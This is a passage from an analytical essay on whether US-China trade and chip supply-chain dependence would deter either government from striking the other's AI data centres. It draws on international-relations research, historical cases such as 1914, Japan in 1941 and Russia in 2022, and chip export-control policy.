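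This is the best available answer to reverse causation. Air freight suits light, valuable goods such as electronics, so the result may apply to chips better than an estimate based on grain or ore would. But the 30 percent is an average over many pairs of countries, most of which had little reason to fear each other. It is also far larger than the effect Martin and colleagues found, and the difference gives a fair idea of how uncertain the figure remains.

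### Trade with one partner and trade with everyone

Martin and colleagues counted disputes from 1950 to 2000 that reached at least a display of force. In their model, as in other bargaining models, two governments try harder to settle when they would lose more from fighting. Trade between them raises that loss, but trade with the rest of the world lowers it, because a country with many other suppliers and customers can more easily do without the one it is fighting.

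To test this, they related the chance of a dispute to the two kinds of trade four years earlier, controlling for factors including alliances, democracy, voting in the United Nations and disputes over the previous twenty years. They then estimated what the risk in 2000 would have been if trade had stayed at its 1970 level. For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, the average chance of a dispute in 2000 was 4.46 percent. It would have been 4.81 percent if only trade between the pair had stayed at its 1970 level, 3.41 percent if only trade with everyone else had, and 3.67 percent if both had. Thirty years of globalisation had therefore made disputes between close neighbours about a fifth more likely.

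The restraining effect in these figures is small. Trade between the typical nearby pair rose by 154 percent relative to GDP over the period, but this reduced the risk by only about 7 percent. The evidence for this effect is also weaker than the evidence for the effect of trade with other countries. When Martin and colleagues compared each pair of countries only with itself at other times, the effect of trade between the pair disappeared, while the effect of trade with other countries remained. They attribute this to poor trade records for countries in conflict, which would hide a real effect. A further test, based on changes in trade that had outside causes, supported both parts of their theory.

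An overview from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites other research finding that global openness reduces conflict. The proposed reason is that third countries prefer peaceful partners, so a state that starts a conflict loses business with them too. The trade data of Martin and colleagues give this explanation little support. After a dispute, a country's exports to third countries did not change significantly, and its imports from them fell by about 5 percent at most.

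This suggests that a country that bombed a rival's data centres would lose mainly its trade with that rival. Third countries might respond more severely to such an attack than to the average dispute, particularly if it disrupted their own supplies. But if they responded as they have in the past, the United States and China would both keep most of their trade with the rest of the world and could use it to replace part of what they lost.

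Martin and colleagues found that trade had an extremely small effect on the risk of conflict between countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart, and the United States and China are much farther apart than that. They reason that most disputes concern borders, minorities and other local matters, so distant countries have little to fight about whether they trade or not. A race for superintelligence gives distant countries a serious reason to fight, so the small effect in past data might not hold for it, but those data don't show that the effect would be large either.

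Two of the three economists later applied the theory to the United States and China. In *The Fragmentation Paradox*, Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig (2025) combined a model of crisis bargaining with a detailed model of world trade for 1995 to 2020. They modeled a conventional war that raised the cost of trade between the two countries by nearly 60 percent. The American loss was largest for a war in 2014, at 14.4 percent of real consumption. Most of that loss came from wartime damage to production, which they set to match past wars, and only about 1.3 percentage points came from trade.

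That is far below the 9 percent in the earlier example. If E were 1.3 (treating a percentage of consumption as roughly the same percentage of GDP), an open strike would become worthwhile once V passed 55, rather than 183 as before. Economic loss would change the decision only for leaders who put the harm from subordination between 33 and 55 percent of a year's GDP. The estimate may well be too low for a strike on AI infrastructure, since the model assumes that trade becomes more expensive but does not stop, and it uses industry data that group advanced chips with other electronics. Still, it shows that losing ordinary trade, even between the world's two largest economies, would be a small part of the cost of a war, and that a large E has to come from losing goods that are hard to replace or from financial losses.

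Mayer and colleagues also simulated a partial decoupling, the deliberate reduction of dependence on a rival. They raised the cost of bringing Chinese goods into the United States by 25 percent, which cut those imports to about a third of their 2018 level. Both countries then had less to lose from war, and the chance of settling a dispute peacefully fell by around 3 percentage points from an assumed 100 percent. They had to assume the starting point because nobody can observe how much the two governments misjudge each other, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size. When they assumed a much more dangerous relationship, with a 70 percent chance of a peaceful settlement, a modest decoupling became worthwhile for the United States because it reduced the damage from a war that was fairly likely anyway.

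### Chokepoints and the study by Pham and Scholten

If ordinary trade adds only a percentage point or so to the cost of war, the liberal argument may rest on the wrong measure of trade. In *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (*Review of International Political Economy*, 2026), Phuong Pham, a doctoral student at the University of Rochester, and Melle Scholten, a lecturer at the University of Twente, argue that the kind of goods states trade matters more than the amount. They expect trade within global value chains, in which several countries each carry out a stage in making a product, to deter escalation far more strongly than other trade, because a conqueror cannot seize the inputs that come from elsewhere.

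Pham and Scholten (2026) explain the mechanism at more length in *The Chain of Peace*, an essay for the defence website War on the Rocks. They describe the deterrent as concentrated at chokepoints, steps in a supply chain that one firm or country controls and that have no ready substitute. A country that sells $1 billion of irreplaceable optics for chipmaking machines has a great deal of leverage over its customers, while one that sells $10 billion of ordinary steel has little, because its customers can buy steel elsewhere. This applies the distinction between sensitivity and vulnerability to particular goods.

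Pham and Scholten use Russia as their example of weak restraint. It invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite extensive trade with Europe, and afterwards redirected its energy exports with manageable disruption. It also wanted things that an army can capture, such as farmland, gas and neon. Pham and Scholten contrast these with advanced chips. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the most advanced chips with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. ASML in turn needs German lasers and optics, and TSMC's factories also depend on Japanese chemicals and mostly American design software. An invader who captured the factories would not gain control of any of these supplies.

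They call the arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. The name distinguishes it from the "silicon shield", the claim that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island. They argue that if TSMC could make chips entirely with Taiwanese inputs, its factories would be a reason to invade. ASML and TSMC can also reportedly disable the chipmaking machines remotely if an invader takes over.

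Pham and Scholten base the wider claim on qualitative comparative analysis of international crises. Researchers record which conditions were present in each crisis, group the cases that share a combination of conditions, and look for combinations that regularly accompany escalation. The method is useful where causes work together, as they would if production chains restrained states only when neither side could seize the missing inputs. It does not produce a coefficient, so the result can't be converted into a percentage reduction in risk and compared with that of Feng and colleagues. Pham and Scholten conclude that production chains are pacifying on the whole and that bringing production home can unintentionally undermine peace.

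Studying crises is useful for the question of AI infrastructure because a government considering a strike is probably already in a confrontation, and the study can show whether economic ties stop a crisis from getting worse. But deep production chains are mostly a product of recent decades and mostly join rich countries, many of them allies. Very few crises have set two great powers with such ties against each other. Pham and Scholten's case study, the chip industry, illustrates the mechanism but hardly tests it, because the prospect of fighting the United States would explain equally well why China has not invaded Taiwan.

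Flores (2020) had earlier tried to measure the content of trade with a more conventional statistical method. It used product-level data to record how well two countries' exports and imports matched, how easily each could replace the other as a buyer or supplier, and how far they competed in third markets. Similar work could eventually quantify Pham and Scholten's claim, although it is difficult for data on pairs of countries to capture dependence through a third country, such as China's need for a Dutch machine with German optics.

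Pham and Scholten think the restraint is weakening. Export controls have forced China to develop substitutes for foreign inputs, so it has less to lose in a conflict, and American subsidies for domestic chip factories could reduce Washington's willingness to defend Taiwan. They acknowledge that controls gain time, and that an analyst who expects a conflict soon might prefer the technological lead. The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) lists the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Taiwan and the United States among the governments reworking their trade policies for national security. Pham and Scholten also draw on the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that dependence on trade makes leaders more peaceful only if they expect to keep their access.

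### Attacks that seek only to destroy

Much of this argument concerns conquest. Rosecrance compares trade with taking territory, Brooks explains why captured factories would be worth little, and Pham and Scholten add that the factories might not run at all. None of this discourages a government that wants its rival's AI infrastructure to stop working. If the reported device for disabling chipmaking machines were used, an invader who wanted the chips would have failed, but a state trying to halt a rival's AI project would have achieved its aim.

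The complexity of the supply chain may even make such an attack more attractive, because a state would need to control every essential step to take over the chain but can sabotage it by breaking only one. Hendrycks and Khoja treat this fragility as a reason to think that strikes would work.

The liberal argument partly applies to AI data centres, because the attacker would suffer economic losses too. If China bombed American data centres, it could expect the United States and its allies to cut off whatever chipmaking equipment and software they still sold to it. If the United States bombed Chinese ones, China could withhold rare earths, metals on which it has already imposed export controls. These losses would come from retaliation rather than the damage itself, because a data centre that trains one country's AI models, unlike a shared chip factory, usually supplies nothing the other country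 needs.

How much China would lose by attacking depends on how much the West still sells it, and American policy on those sales has shifted back and forth. Pham and Scholten note that Washington lifted restrictions on exports of chip-design software in July 2025 and eased licensing for Nvidia's H200, an advanced chip, in January 2026. Tighter controls would leave China with less trade to lose, and so with fewer economic reasons not to attack.

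The statistics apply less well to attacks on AI infrastructure than the mechanism does. An open missile attack on a data centre would count as a militarised dispute, but malware or a fire of unknown origin generally would not, because the definition requires one state to direct military force openly against another. Studies of these disputes therefore cannot show whether trade discourages covert sabotage or, as the earlier arithmetic suggested, shifts governments towards it.

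*Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade* (2026) used a database of news events to separate fighting from military posturing, sanctions and diplomatic quarrels, and found that over the past decade governments had steadily replaced military confrontation with economic coercion. This does not prove that trade caused the change, but it does mean that militarised disputes can decline while hostility continues in another form. Sabotage may be one such form.

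Past disputes also involved much lower stakes than those Hendrycks and Khoja describe. A quarrel over fishing grounds or a stretch of border matters little to either side, so even a moderate loss of trade can be reason enough to settle it. An average over many such quarrels is a poor guide to how a government will act when it thinks it is about to lose its independence. It may be a better guide to how a government will act if it shares Fearon's lower estimate of the danger.

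Trade could also restrain states much earlier, by making a rival's AI project seem less threatening. Feng and colleagues' finding on strategic rivalry suggests this, and a government that did not see the other as an enemy would think its own subordination less likely. But the United States and China became strategic rivals while trading on an enormous scale, so the effect was too weak to prevent their rivalry, though it may have slowed it.

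Pham and Scholten believe their argument extends to blockades and other measures short of invasion, though they expect the deterrent to be strongest against full-scale conflict. They add that governments must be able to signal credibly which actions they will retaliate against and which reversals they will reward. A state could do this fairly easily for the bombing of a data centre by announcing in advance which exports it would stop. For sabotage, it would also have to convince the attacker that it could find out who was responsible.

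## The realist view that dependence fails to restrain and can provoke

Realists explain international politics mainly by states' competition for security in a world with no government above them. They doubt that trade makes war less likely, for several reasons that writers often fail to distinguish. Many argue that security outranks wealth, so a government that fears for its survival will accept economic loss. Some add that dependence is a weakness that a state may try to escape by force. Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, holds that dependence restrains a state while its leaders expect to keep access to foreign goods and markets, and provokes it once they expect to lose that access.

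If security outranks wealth, trade policy can do little to stop a government that feels mortally threatened from striking a rival's AI infrastructure. But if Copeland is right, a government can make a strike on its own data centres more or less likely by shaping what its rival expects from future trade.

### Security before wealth

Kenneth Waltz, an influential realist, wrote in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that interdependence can promote either peace or war, but only weakly. He pointed to the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, which fell apart even though their regions depended on each other far more closely than separate countries do. Waltz also suspected that interdependence is more an effect of peace than a cause of it.

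Yugoslavia is the better of Waltz's two examples, because its breakup led to years of war between regions that had shared one economy. The Soviet Union broke up mostly without fighting, so its collapse is evidence that economic ties can't hold a state together, but not that they fail to prevent attacks.

John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago applied the argument to China in *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, a book extract that The National Interest published in 2014. He reasons that a state must survive to prosper, so survival usually takes priority when the two conflict. He thinks nationalism can also override the desire for prosperity. Chinese leaders have said they would fight if Taiwan declared independence, even though they believe a war would damage China's economy. Mearsheimer concedes that trade may restrain states in some circumstances, but he doubts that it can keep Asia peaceful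 for decades.

He also gives reasons why leaders may expect to lose less than liberals suppose. Most governments that start wars expect a quick victory, and a short war against one opponent disrupts little trade. A state in economic trouble may also have little to lose. Iraq, for example, invaded Kuwait in 1990 partly because Kuwait was depressing the oil price by pumping too much. The expectation of quick success applies especially to a strike on a data centre, which the attacker may imagine will be over in a night.

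In the formula for the attacker's choice, Mearsheimer is describing leaders whose V, the loss they expect from subordination, is too high for trade to matter. Realists disagree about whether a rival's AI project really threatens a state's survival. In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue for a policy of restraint that draws on defensive realism, which holds that great powers are fairly secure and expansion is mostly unnecessary. They write that nuclear deterrence protects the United States, so China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten the country's existence, and a gap in AI matters only if it grows large enough to endanger the American homeland. This view is close to Fearon's, and under it economic loss could still influence the decision to attack. But their argument is about American security, and Chinese leaders might feel less safe because their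 nuclear arsenal is smaller.

### Dependence as a weakness

A state that imports its oil or its chips can lose them in a crisis. Jack Snyder's review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* describes the realist position that interdependence means vulnerability, and that a state may try to end it by seizing the resources and markets it needs to be self-sufficient. Waltz made the milder point that states avoid depending heavily on goods that others might withhold in wartime, when they can.

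The claim that dependence fails to restrain is easier to defend than the claim that it provokes. Governments usually respond to dependence by stockpiling, subsidising domestic producers or finding other suppliers. Force makes sense only if an army can capture what the state lacks. Armies could capture oil fields, but Pham and Scholten argue that this is mostly not true of chip factories. A strike that only destroys a facility does not give the attacker what it lacks.

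The argument that dependence is simply a danger is also hard to reconcile with the choices of Japan between 1880 and 1930 and China after 1980. Both deliberately became more dependent on foreign trade because trade was the quickest way to become a great power.

### Copeland's trade expectations theory

Copeland (2022) argues in *When Trade Leads to War* that trade makes a state richer and technologically stronger, which supports its military power in the long run, but also exposes it to embargoes. In his account, leaders who expect trade to continue accept this risk and behave moderately to protect their access. If they come to expect that others will cut them off, they foresee economic and then military decline, and may decide to secure the goods or markets by force while they still can.

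A state that worries about its supplies may take control of a neighbour or build a larger navy. Its trading partners may see this as aggression and restrict trade further, which makes the state worry more. Copeland calls this a trade-security spiral.

Under this theory, E, the economic loss from striking, should include only the trade the attacker would otherwise have kept. Suppose the 9 percent of GDP lost in the earlier example consists of 3 percent a year for three years, and the attacker's leaders think there is an even chance that the rival will end this trade anyway. Only half the loss then results from the strike, and the V needed to justify an attack falls from about 183 to about 108. If the prospect of losing access also raises the leaders' estimate of the chance of subordination from 20 to 30 percent, the threshold falls to about 72. Expecting to lose the trade weakens a restraint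 on attacking, while a greater fear of subordination adds a motive, and a state could experience either without the other.

Copeland tested the theory in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), which covers 40 periods of crisis or war among great powers between 1790 and 1991. According to a review by Responsible Statecraft, he found that interdependence played a moderate to strong causal role in 30 of them. Benjamin Fordham, a political scientist at Binghamton University, was unconvinced. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book, he objects that Copeland examines some cases in depth but covers others in a few sentences, and never defines a great power. China counts as one in the Opium War of 1839 but not in the Korean War. The figure of 30 therefore depends heavily on Copeland's judgement, and the detailed cases are better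 evidence than the total.

### Britain and Germany in 1914

The First World War is the standard realist example. Waltz notes that Britain and Germany were each other's second-best customers. According to a table in Gartzke and Lupu's *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012), Germany accounted for about 10 percent of Britain's trade in 1913, and Britain for about 12 percent of Germany's. Germany also did 7 percent of its trade with France and 13.5 percent with Russia, so nearly a third of its trade was with the three great powers it was fighting by early August 1914. The Hudson Institute's *China's Rise and the Road to War* puts Germany's total trade at 38 percent of its GDP. Together these figures imply that trade equal to roughly 12 percent of German GDP was at risk, although the loss of income would have been smaller because Germany could replace some of that trade.

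Governments expected to lose this trade only briefly. German war plans counted on defeating France within weeks. The British government also expected a short war, and at first let firms keep exporting cotton, jute and steel to Germany because it thought the German army could not turn them into anything useful in time.

Estimates of what the belligerents lost differ greatly. In *Collateral Damage* (2005), Glick and Taylor used trade data from 1870 to 1997 to estimate how much war reduces trade between pairs of countries. They calculated that the trade lost because of the First World War cost twice the economic value of the people killed or disabled. *Commerce and Conflict* (2015), by Joanne Gowa and Raymond Hicks, found that the belligerents turned to other suppliers and customers, which kept their losses from disrupted trade small compared with the other costs of the war.

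The two estimates differ partly because they count different losses. Glick and Taylor include the losses of neutral countries and the years after a war when trade stays depressed, and in their estimates those later years make the total three to four times as large. Gowa and Hicks cover the belligerents' costs during the war. A government deciding whether to attack would probably give most weight to its own losses in the first few years, so the smaller estimate is the better guide to what might restrain it.

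Mearsheimer thinks politics overwhelmed economics in this case. In his view, Germany was mainly responsible for the war and wanted to stop Russia from growing stronger and to dominate Europe. The first aim is close to the motive in the MAIM proposal. If he is right about Germany, a third of a country's trade was not enough to stop a preventive war.

Gartzke and Lupu dispute this reading. They divide Europe into a western group with close economic ties, to which Russia was attached, and an eastern group with few. Between 1871 and 1913 the western powers came close to war several times, including over Siam in 1893, Sudan in 1898 and Morocco in 1905 and 1911, but settled each time. Disputes in the east led to several wars, including those of 1876, 1885 and 1897. The war of 1914 also began in the east, between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, whose trade had collapsed after Austria-Hungary stopped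 importing Serbian livestock in 1906. Alliances then drew in the western powers.

This explains where the war started better than it explains why Germany chose to support Austria-Hungary and then declared war on Russia, its largest trading partner in the table. The western crises mostly concerned colonies, which mattered less to the great powers than the balance of power in Europe. Gartzke and Lupu also acknowledge that they have not traced the leaders' reasoning in each crisis. We would expect this pattern if trade helps settle disputes over limited stakes but fails when leaders fear for their country's position.

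The outbreak of war in 1914 also gives Copeland's theory some support. Patrick McDonald and Kevin Sweeney, whose work Gartzke and Lupu build on, found that countries with lower trade barriers were less prone to conflict between 1865 and 1914. They also found that Germany and Russia had been raising tariffs against each other before the war. The rising tariffs could have made German leaders pessimistic about future trade with Russia, but they could also have been a symptom of hostility that had other causes.

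### Japan in 1941

Japan's case fits Copeland's theory best. By 1940, Japan was buying about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. It had been fighting in China since 1937, and in July 1941 it moved troops into southern Indochina. President Franklin Roosevelt responded by freezing Japanese assets, which in practice became an oil embargo. Britain and the Dutch government in exile, which controlled the East Indies oil fields, joined in. Japanese planners thought the country's oil stocks would last two years at most, and less in a major war.

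By the time Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, the embargo had already cut off most of the trade it stood to lose by going to war, and each month of waiting used up more of the navy's fuel. Japanese leaders planned to seize the oil of the East Indies and hoped the United States would settle rather than fight a long war. Many of them nevertheless thought Japan would probably lose, as Fordham notes from the evidence in Copeland's book.

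Japan took the oil fields in 1942 but could not protect the sea route home. Allied submarines and aircraft sank so many of its tankers that almost no oil was reaching Japan by early 1945. It lost its empire, merchant fleet and most of its industrial production.

The case also supports the argument that states will use force to escape dependence, but only for the period after the embargo had made dependence intolerable. Japan had accepted its dependence for decades before that. Copeland traces the change to the 1930s, when France, Britain and the United States increasingly closed their markets to outsiders. Japan then expanded its control over its neighbours, which gave Britain and the United States new grounds for restricting its supplies.

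An embargo is most dangerous when the target's leaders see every way of ending it as a defeat. The oil embargo on Japan does not by itself explain the war. Japan could probably have regained its oil supply by withdrawing from China, as Washington demanded, but its leaders valued its position as a great power above both trade and safety. Fordham suggests that domestic politics, including assassinations of their opponents, had helped put these uncompromising leaders in power. Different leaders might have withdrawn.

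### Russia and Europe in 2022

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union bought about 40 percent of its gas from Russia, and oil and gas exports provided more than half of the Russian government's revenue, so both sides appeared to have a great deal to lose. Copeland argues that President Vladimir Putin thought a cut in gas supplies would hurt Europe more than Russia, because Europe would pay more for less gas while higher prices would keep Russia's income from falling more than slightly. Europeans had also kept buying Russian energy after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Putin expected to defeat Ukraine within weeks and did not expect a strong European response.

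He was wrong about both, but the immediate economic loss was still modest. Russia's economy shrank by about 1 to 2 percent in 2022. *American Firms Should Leave China* (Johnson et al., 2023) reports that the EU paid Russia €140 billion for energy between March 2022 and March 2023. Russia found it easier to redirect its oil exports than the gas it had piped to Europe. Western governments also froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves.

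Copeland also thinks the prospect of losing leverage from gas exports added to Putin's feeling that it was now or never. In 2010, geologists found a gas field in eastern Ukraine holding an estimated two trillion cubic metres, or about five years of EU consumption. If western companies developed it, Ukraine could stop buying Russian gas and start competing with Russia in Europe.

This is the least convincing application of his theory. Shell signed an agreement to develop the field in 2013 but gave up the project in 2015, so the competition was hardly imminent in 2022. Copeland himself treats energy as reinforcing other motives, mainly fear of NATO and the wish to restore the Russian empire. The case better supports the view that security and national ambition outrank wealth. It also illustrates how, when dependence is unequal, a state may attack because it thinks others need its goods too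 much to punish it.

### Trade between enemies

*Sleeping with the Enemy* (Levy and Barbieri, 1999) tests the assumption that war would end trade, which it points out liberals share with realists who worry about supplies being cut off. It compares trade between pairs of states before and after they fought, in a period that began in 1870, and finds no significant effect in most cases. Trade sometimes fell for a while, but it usually recovered and often ended up higher than before. In a later passage that Mearsheimer quotes, Levy and Barbieri add that enemies have traded even during all-out wars for independence or global dominance.

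Glick and Taylor used a larger dataset and got a very different result. They compared each pair of countries with itself over time, controlled for changes such as GDP growth, and found that war sharply reduced trade and that the effect lasted for years. They also cite a study by Charles Anderton and John Carter in which wars involving major powers reduced trade, whereas the wars without major powers that Barbieri and Levy examined did not. A conflict between the United States and China would involve major powers, so it would be rash to expect trade to continue normally.

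Still, trade rarely stops all at once, and Mariya Grinberg explains in *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* which parts survive. A government may let firms sell the enemy products that would take longer to turn into military strength than the war is likely to last. It may also allow trade whose loss would permanently damage an important industry at home. Midway through the First World War, for example, Britain licensed imports of German hosiery needles because its textile factories could not do without them. Governments cut trade further as a war becomes longer or more threatening, and in a war for survival they usually give up even goods that important industries need.

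The war in Ukraine follows this pattern fairly closely. Ukraine did not ban direct imports from Russia until April 2022 or direct exports until that September, and pipelines carried Russian gas across Ukraine until January 2025. The United States, with less at stake, was still importing Russian palladium years into the war. In some smaller wars, enemies stopped trading immediately. Grinberg's *Trade in War* gives the Falklands War of 1982 and the Kargil War of 1999 between India and Pakistan as examples.

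After a strike on AI infrastructure, advanced chips and chipmaking equipment would probably be among the first goods the victim withheld, because they matter directly to the rivalry. Trade in clothing, furniture and most medicines might continue if the fighting stayed limited. The attacker would then lose much less than the total value of its trade with the victim. If both governments saw the struggle as existential, nearly all trade would end, but they would already have decided to accept that loss.

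### Wars that did not happen

A list of wars between trading partners can show that trade sometimes fails to prevent war, but it can't show how often, because it leaves out the wars that trade prevented. Fordham makes this objection to Copeland's 40 cases, all of which involved a crisis or war. They omit, for example, the long friendship between Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. If the growing value of trade helped to keep that peace, Copeland's method underestimates trade's importance. Gartzke and Lupu add that the leaders who worry most about trade may avoid crises altogether, leaving little evidence of their caution.

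East Asia may be a large example of economic interdependence restraining war. *Mutually Assured Disruption* (2024), an article in *World Politics*, argues that globalisation and regional interdependence are a major reason why the region has had no interstate war since China invaded Vietnam in 1979. The article admits that this is difficult to prove. American alliances and nuclear weapons could also explain much of the peace.

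Liberals can also accept Copeland's account of 1941, and use his theory to answer the realist reading of 1914, by saying that leaders fought because they expected trade to end. Fordham argues that this is a liberal theory anyway, since leaders deciding whether to fight should always have compared war with the future trade they would give up, and scholars used current trade only because they could measure it. Gartzke likewise suggests recasting Copeland's theory as an extension of both schools. The label matters little for AI. But if trade restrains only leaders who are confident of keeping it, as this reply implies, the current volume of US-China trade is poor evidence that either government feels restrained.

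### Chip controls and China's expectations

Copeland applied his theory to chips in August 2022. He wrote that China depended on Taiwan for more than 90 percent of its advanced chips, much as Japan had depended on American and British oil. If Chinese leaders came to expect the United States to cut off that supply, they might decide to take the island. That June, a prominent Chinese economist had said that China should seize Taiwan's chip factories if Washington imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Copeland advised the Biden administration to reassure Beijing that it would keep receiving Taiwanese chips, even if it could not have the Dutch machines needed to make them.

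Two months later the administration restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. On Copeland's theory, this weakened the restraint on China. Chinese leaders who expect to lose foreign chips whatever they do have less reason to avoid provoking a cut-off. If they also expect the United States to pull far ahead in AI, they have more reason to fear the future.

China's position differs from Japan's in 1941. Seizing oil fields would have let Japan's ships sail, but striking American data centres would not restore China's access to chips. China's motive would be to improve its relative position by slowing the United States to a pace it could match. The 1941 embargo also threatened to immobilise Japan's navy within about two years. Chip controls have slowed China's AI developers, but its armed forces can operate without the best chips, and Washington has repeatedly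 relaxed some of the rules. China has not attacked Taiwan in the four years since the controls began, which counts against the idea that any serious restriction provokes war but hardly tests Copeland's claim about leaders who expect to lose access completely.

Supporters of the controls care more about what China can do than about what it expects. Pham and Scholten say the time gained matters because advanced chips support autonomous weapons, military command systems and mass surveillance. They cite figures giving China about 15 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and the United States 74 percent. They also cite assessments that China will not have a working machine for making the most advanced chips before 2030. If China cannot build a dominating AI system, the United States also has less reason to attack Chinese data centres.

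The controls do much less to limit China's ability to strike. Its missiles can already reach targets across a wide area, and its intelligence services can sabotage equipment without superhuman AI, though better AI would help with cyberattacks. The controls therefore probably make an American strike less attractive because they slow China's AI projects, but they may make a Chinese strike more attractive because they widen the American lead.

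Both views predict that China will subsidise its own chip industry, so its drive for self-sufficiency is not evidence for either. They differ over when the danger is greatest. Copeland's theory implies that China would be most tempted to use force soon after a severe and apparently permanent cut-off, while it still had no substitutes. If denying China advanced chips restrains it, the danger should be low in that period and rise once China can make its own.

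If China made fewer preparations for sabotage or for an attack on Taiwan after controls were loosened and chip sales resumed, that would also support Copeland, especially if records of Chinese leaders' discussions linked the two. More assertive behaviour as China's computing power grew would support the case for denial. Washington tends to tighten controls when relations are already getting worse, so any hostility that follows may have the same cause as the tightening rather than result from it. A change unrelated to Chinese behaviour, such as an American court striking down a rule, would be a much better test.

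## What a strike would do to chip supply and to Taiwan

American chip controls hurt China because no country, including the United States, can make an advanced AI chip alone. For the same reason, an attack on one stage of chip production harms companies far from the target and may harm the attacker too. The first two premises of the economic objection are that a strike would destroy something the attacker needs and that the loss would be large. Whether they are true depends mostly on what the attacker hits.

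### From design to finished chip

American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most of the processors that train and run AI models. Their engineers use software from Synopsys and Cadence, two other American firms that sell almost all chip-design software (Natalucci and Rebucci, *Chips & tokens at the fault lines*, 2026). Neither Nvidia nor AMD owns a chip factory.

A manufacturer prints the design onto wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project the pattern as light onto a layer of light-sensitive chemicals. ASML, the only company that makes these machines, buys its lasers from Trumpf and its optics from Zeiss, both German companies. The leading wafer makers, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, are Japanese, as are the main suppliers of the light-sensitive chemicals. Tokyo Electron, another Japanese company, makes much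 of the equipment that treats the wafers before and after printing.

TSMC makes chips for AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Nvidia, including nearly all of Nvidia's AI processors. According to Bloomberg Economics (2026), TSMC earns 70 percent of all revenue from making chips for other companies, and Taiwan as a whole makes 62 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations. These shares understate the dependence, because much of the remaining capacity belongs to Samsung and Intel, and adapting a chip designed for TSMC's process to theirs can take a year or more.

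The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, puts the HBM share of two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, at about 85 percent. The American firm Micron has the rest.

In the last stage, packaging, a factory mounts the processor and its memory on a shared base. TSMC packages most AI chips, largely in Taiwan, and other Taiwanese companies then build the servers. A new chip factory in the United States replaces only one of these suppliers. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 of them in Taiwan, as Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, notes in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

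### What China lacks and what others need from it

China has companies at almost every stage of the chip supply chain, but those working at the advanced end are small or depend on foreign equipment. Its leading manufacturer, SMIC, makes processors for Huawei on a 7-nanometre process, a generation that TSMC introduced in 2018. Goujon and colleagues calculate that TSMC's capacity on finer processes is more than 11 times Huawei and SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres. Foreign firms still supply about three quarters of the chipmaking equipment sold in China. Natalucci and Rebucci think China is probably five to ten years from producing the design software or EUV machines it would need for independence.

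Other countries need China mainly for raw materials and cheaper components. China mines more than 60 percent of the world's rare earths and does 90 percent of the processing. Chipmaking machines contain rare earth magnets, so a long export ban could eventually affect ASML and TSMC. China produces about 79 percent of the world's germanium, which is essential to the cores of optical fibres. A rack of AI processors can need dozens of times more fibre than an ordinary server rack. China also dominates the supply of gallium, a metal important for power electronics and radio-frequency chips.

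Older types of chip, which control power, sensors and motors, make up nearly 90 percent of chips sold worldwide by number. China had 40 percent of the capacity to make them in 2025, up from 32 percent in 2023, and Goujon and colleagues expect it to have about half by the end of the decade. China is also a major centre for assembling and testing ordinary chips. It buys between a third and a half of all chips sold, so American designers would lose a good deal of revenue if they could no longer sell there.

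Data centres also need transformers, switchgear and batteries. China dominates battery production, but it is less dominant in heavy electrical equipment because Japanese and South Korean companies also make it and are preparing to expand. Losing Chinese suppliers could lengthen the equipment queues that already delay American data centres, but it probably wouldn't stop construction.

A halt at TSMC would stop production of new AI servers within weeks, because nobody can build one without the processor. A magnet shortage would reach chip production only after toolmakers and their suppliers had used up their stocks, but it could last a long time, since opening a rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the world is highly sensitive to the loss of Taiwan's chips and highly vulnerable to the loss of China's rare earths.

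### Attacking a data centre

If a state bombs a data centre on its rival's territory, every chip factory keeps running. The victim will want to replace the processors it lost, so other customers of TSMC may have to wait longer for theirs. If China were the attacker, this delay would hurt it little, because Chinese companies have been losing access to foreign factories for AI chips since 2020.

The first premise therefore fails for the direct damage, but retaliation could disrupt chip supply without harming a factory. Chinese chipmakers need foreign engineers and spare parts to keep their most advanced machines working. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would use American jurisdiction over foreign companies to force the Netherlands and Japan to restrict this servicing for equipment already under export controls. Goujon and colleagues warn that the machines could then degrade and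 eventually fail. After a Chinese attack on American soil, the two countries might restrict servicing voluntarily. If the United States attacked first, China could withhold tungsten, molybdenum and magnets from the companies that build chipmaking machines.

Bloomberg Economics has modelled a much milder crisis, in which Chinese and Taiwanese forces clash on a small scale, the United States and China impose 25 percent tariffs on each other, and China and American allies impose 5 percent tariffs on each other. In the first year, China loses 0.6 percent of GDP and the United States loses 0.2 percent. If the other numbers in the example of an attacker's choice stay the same, these losses would raise the minimum V that justifies a strike from about 33 to about 43 for China and about 37 for the United States, which would rarely change a decision.

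Governments would surely respond more harshly to bombs on their own territory than to a collision between ships, so these figures are a lower bound. But they are far below the 9 percent in the original example. Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig estimate that lost trade would add only about 1.3 percentage points to American losses in a war with China, which suggests that retaliation limited to ordinary trade would not close the gap. Reaching 9 percent would require retaliation that cut off irreplaceable goods for a long time, or a conflict that spread to Taiwan.

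### Attacking a chip factory

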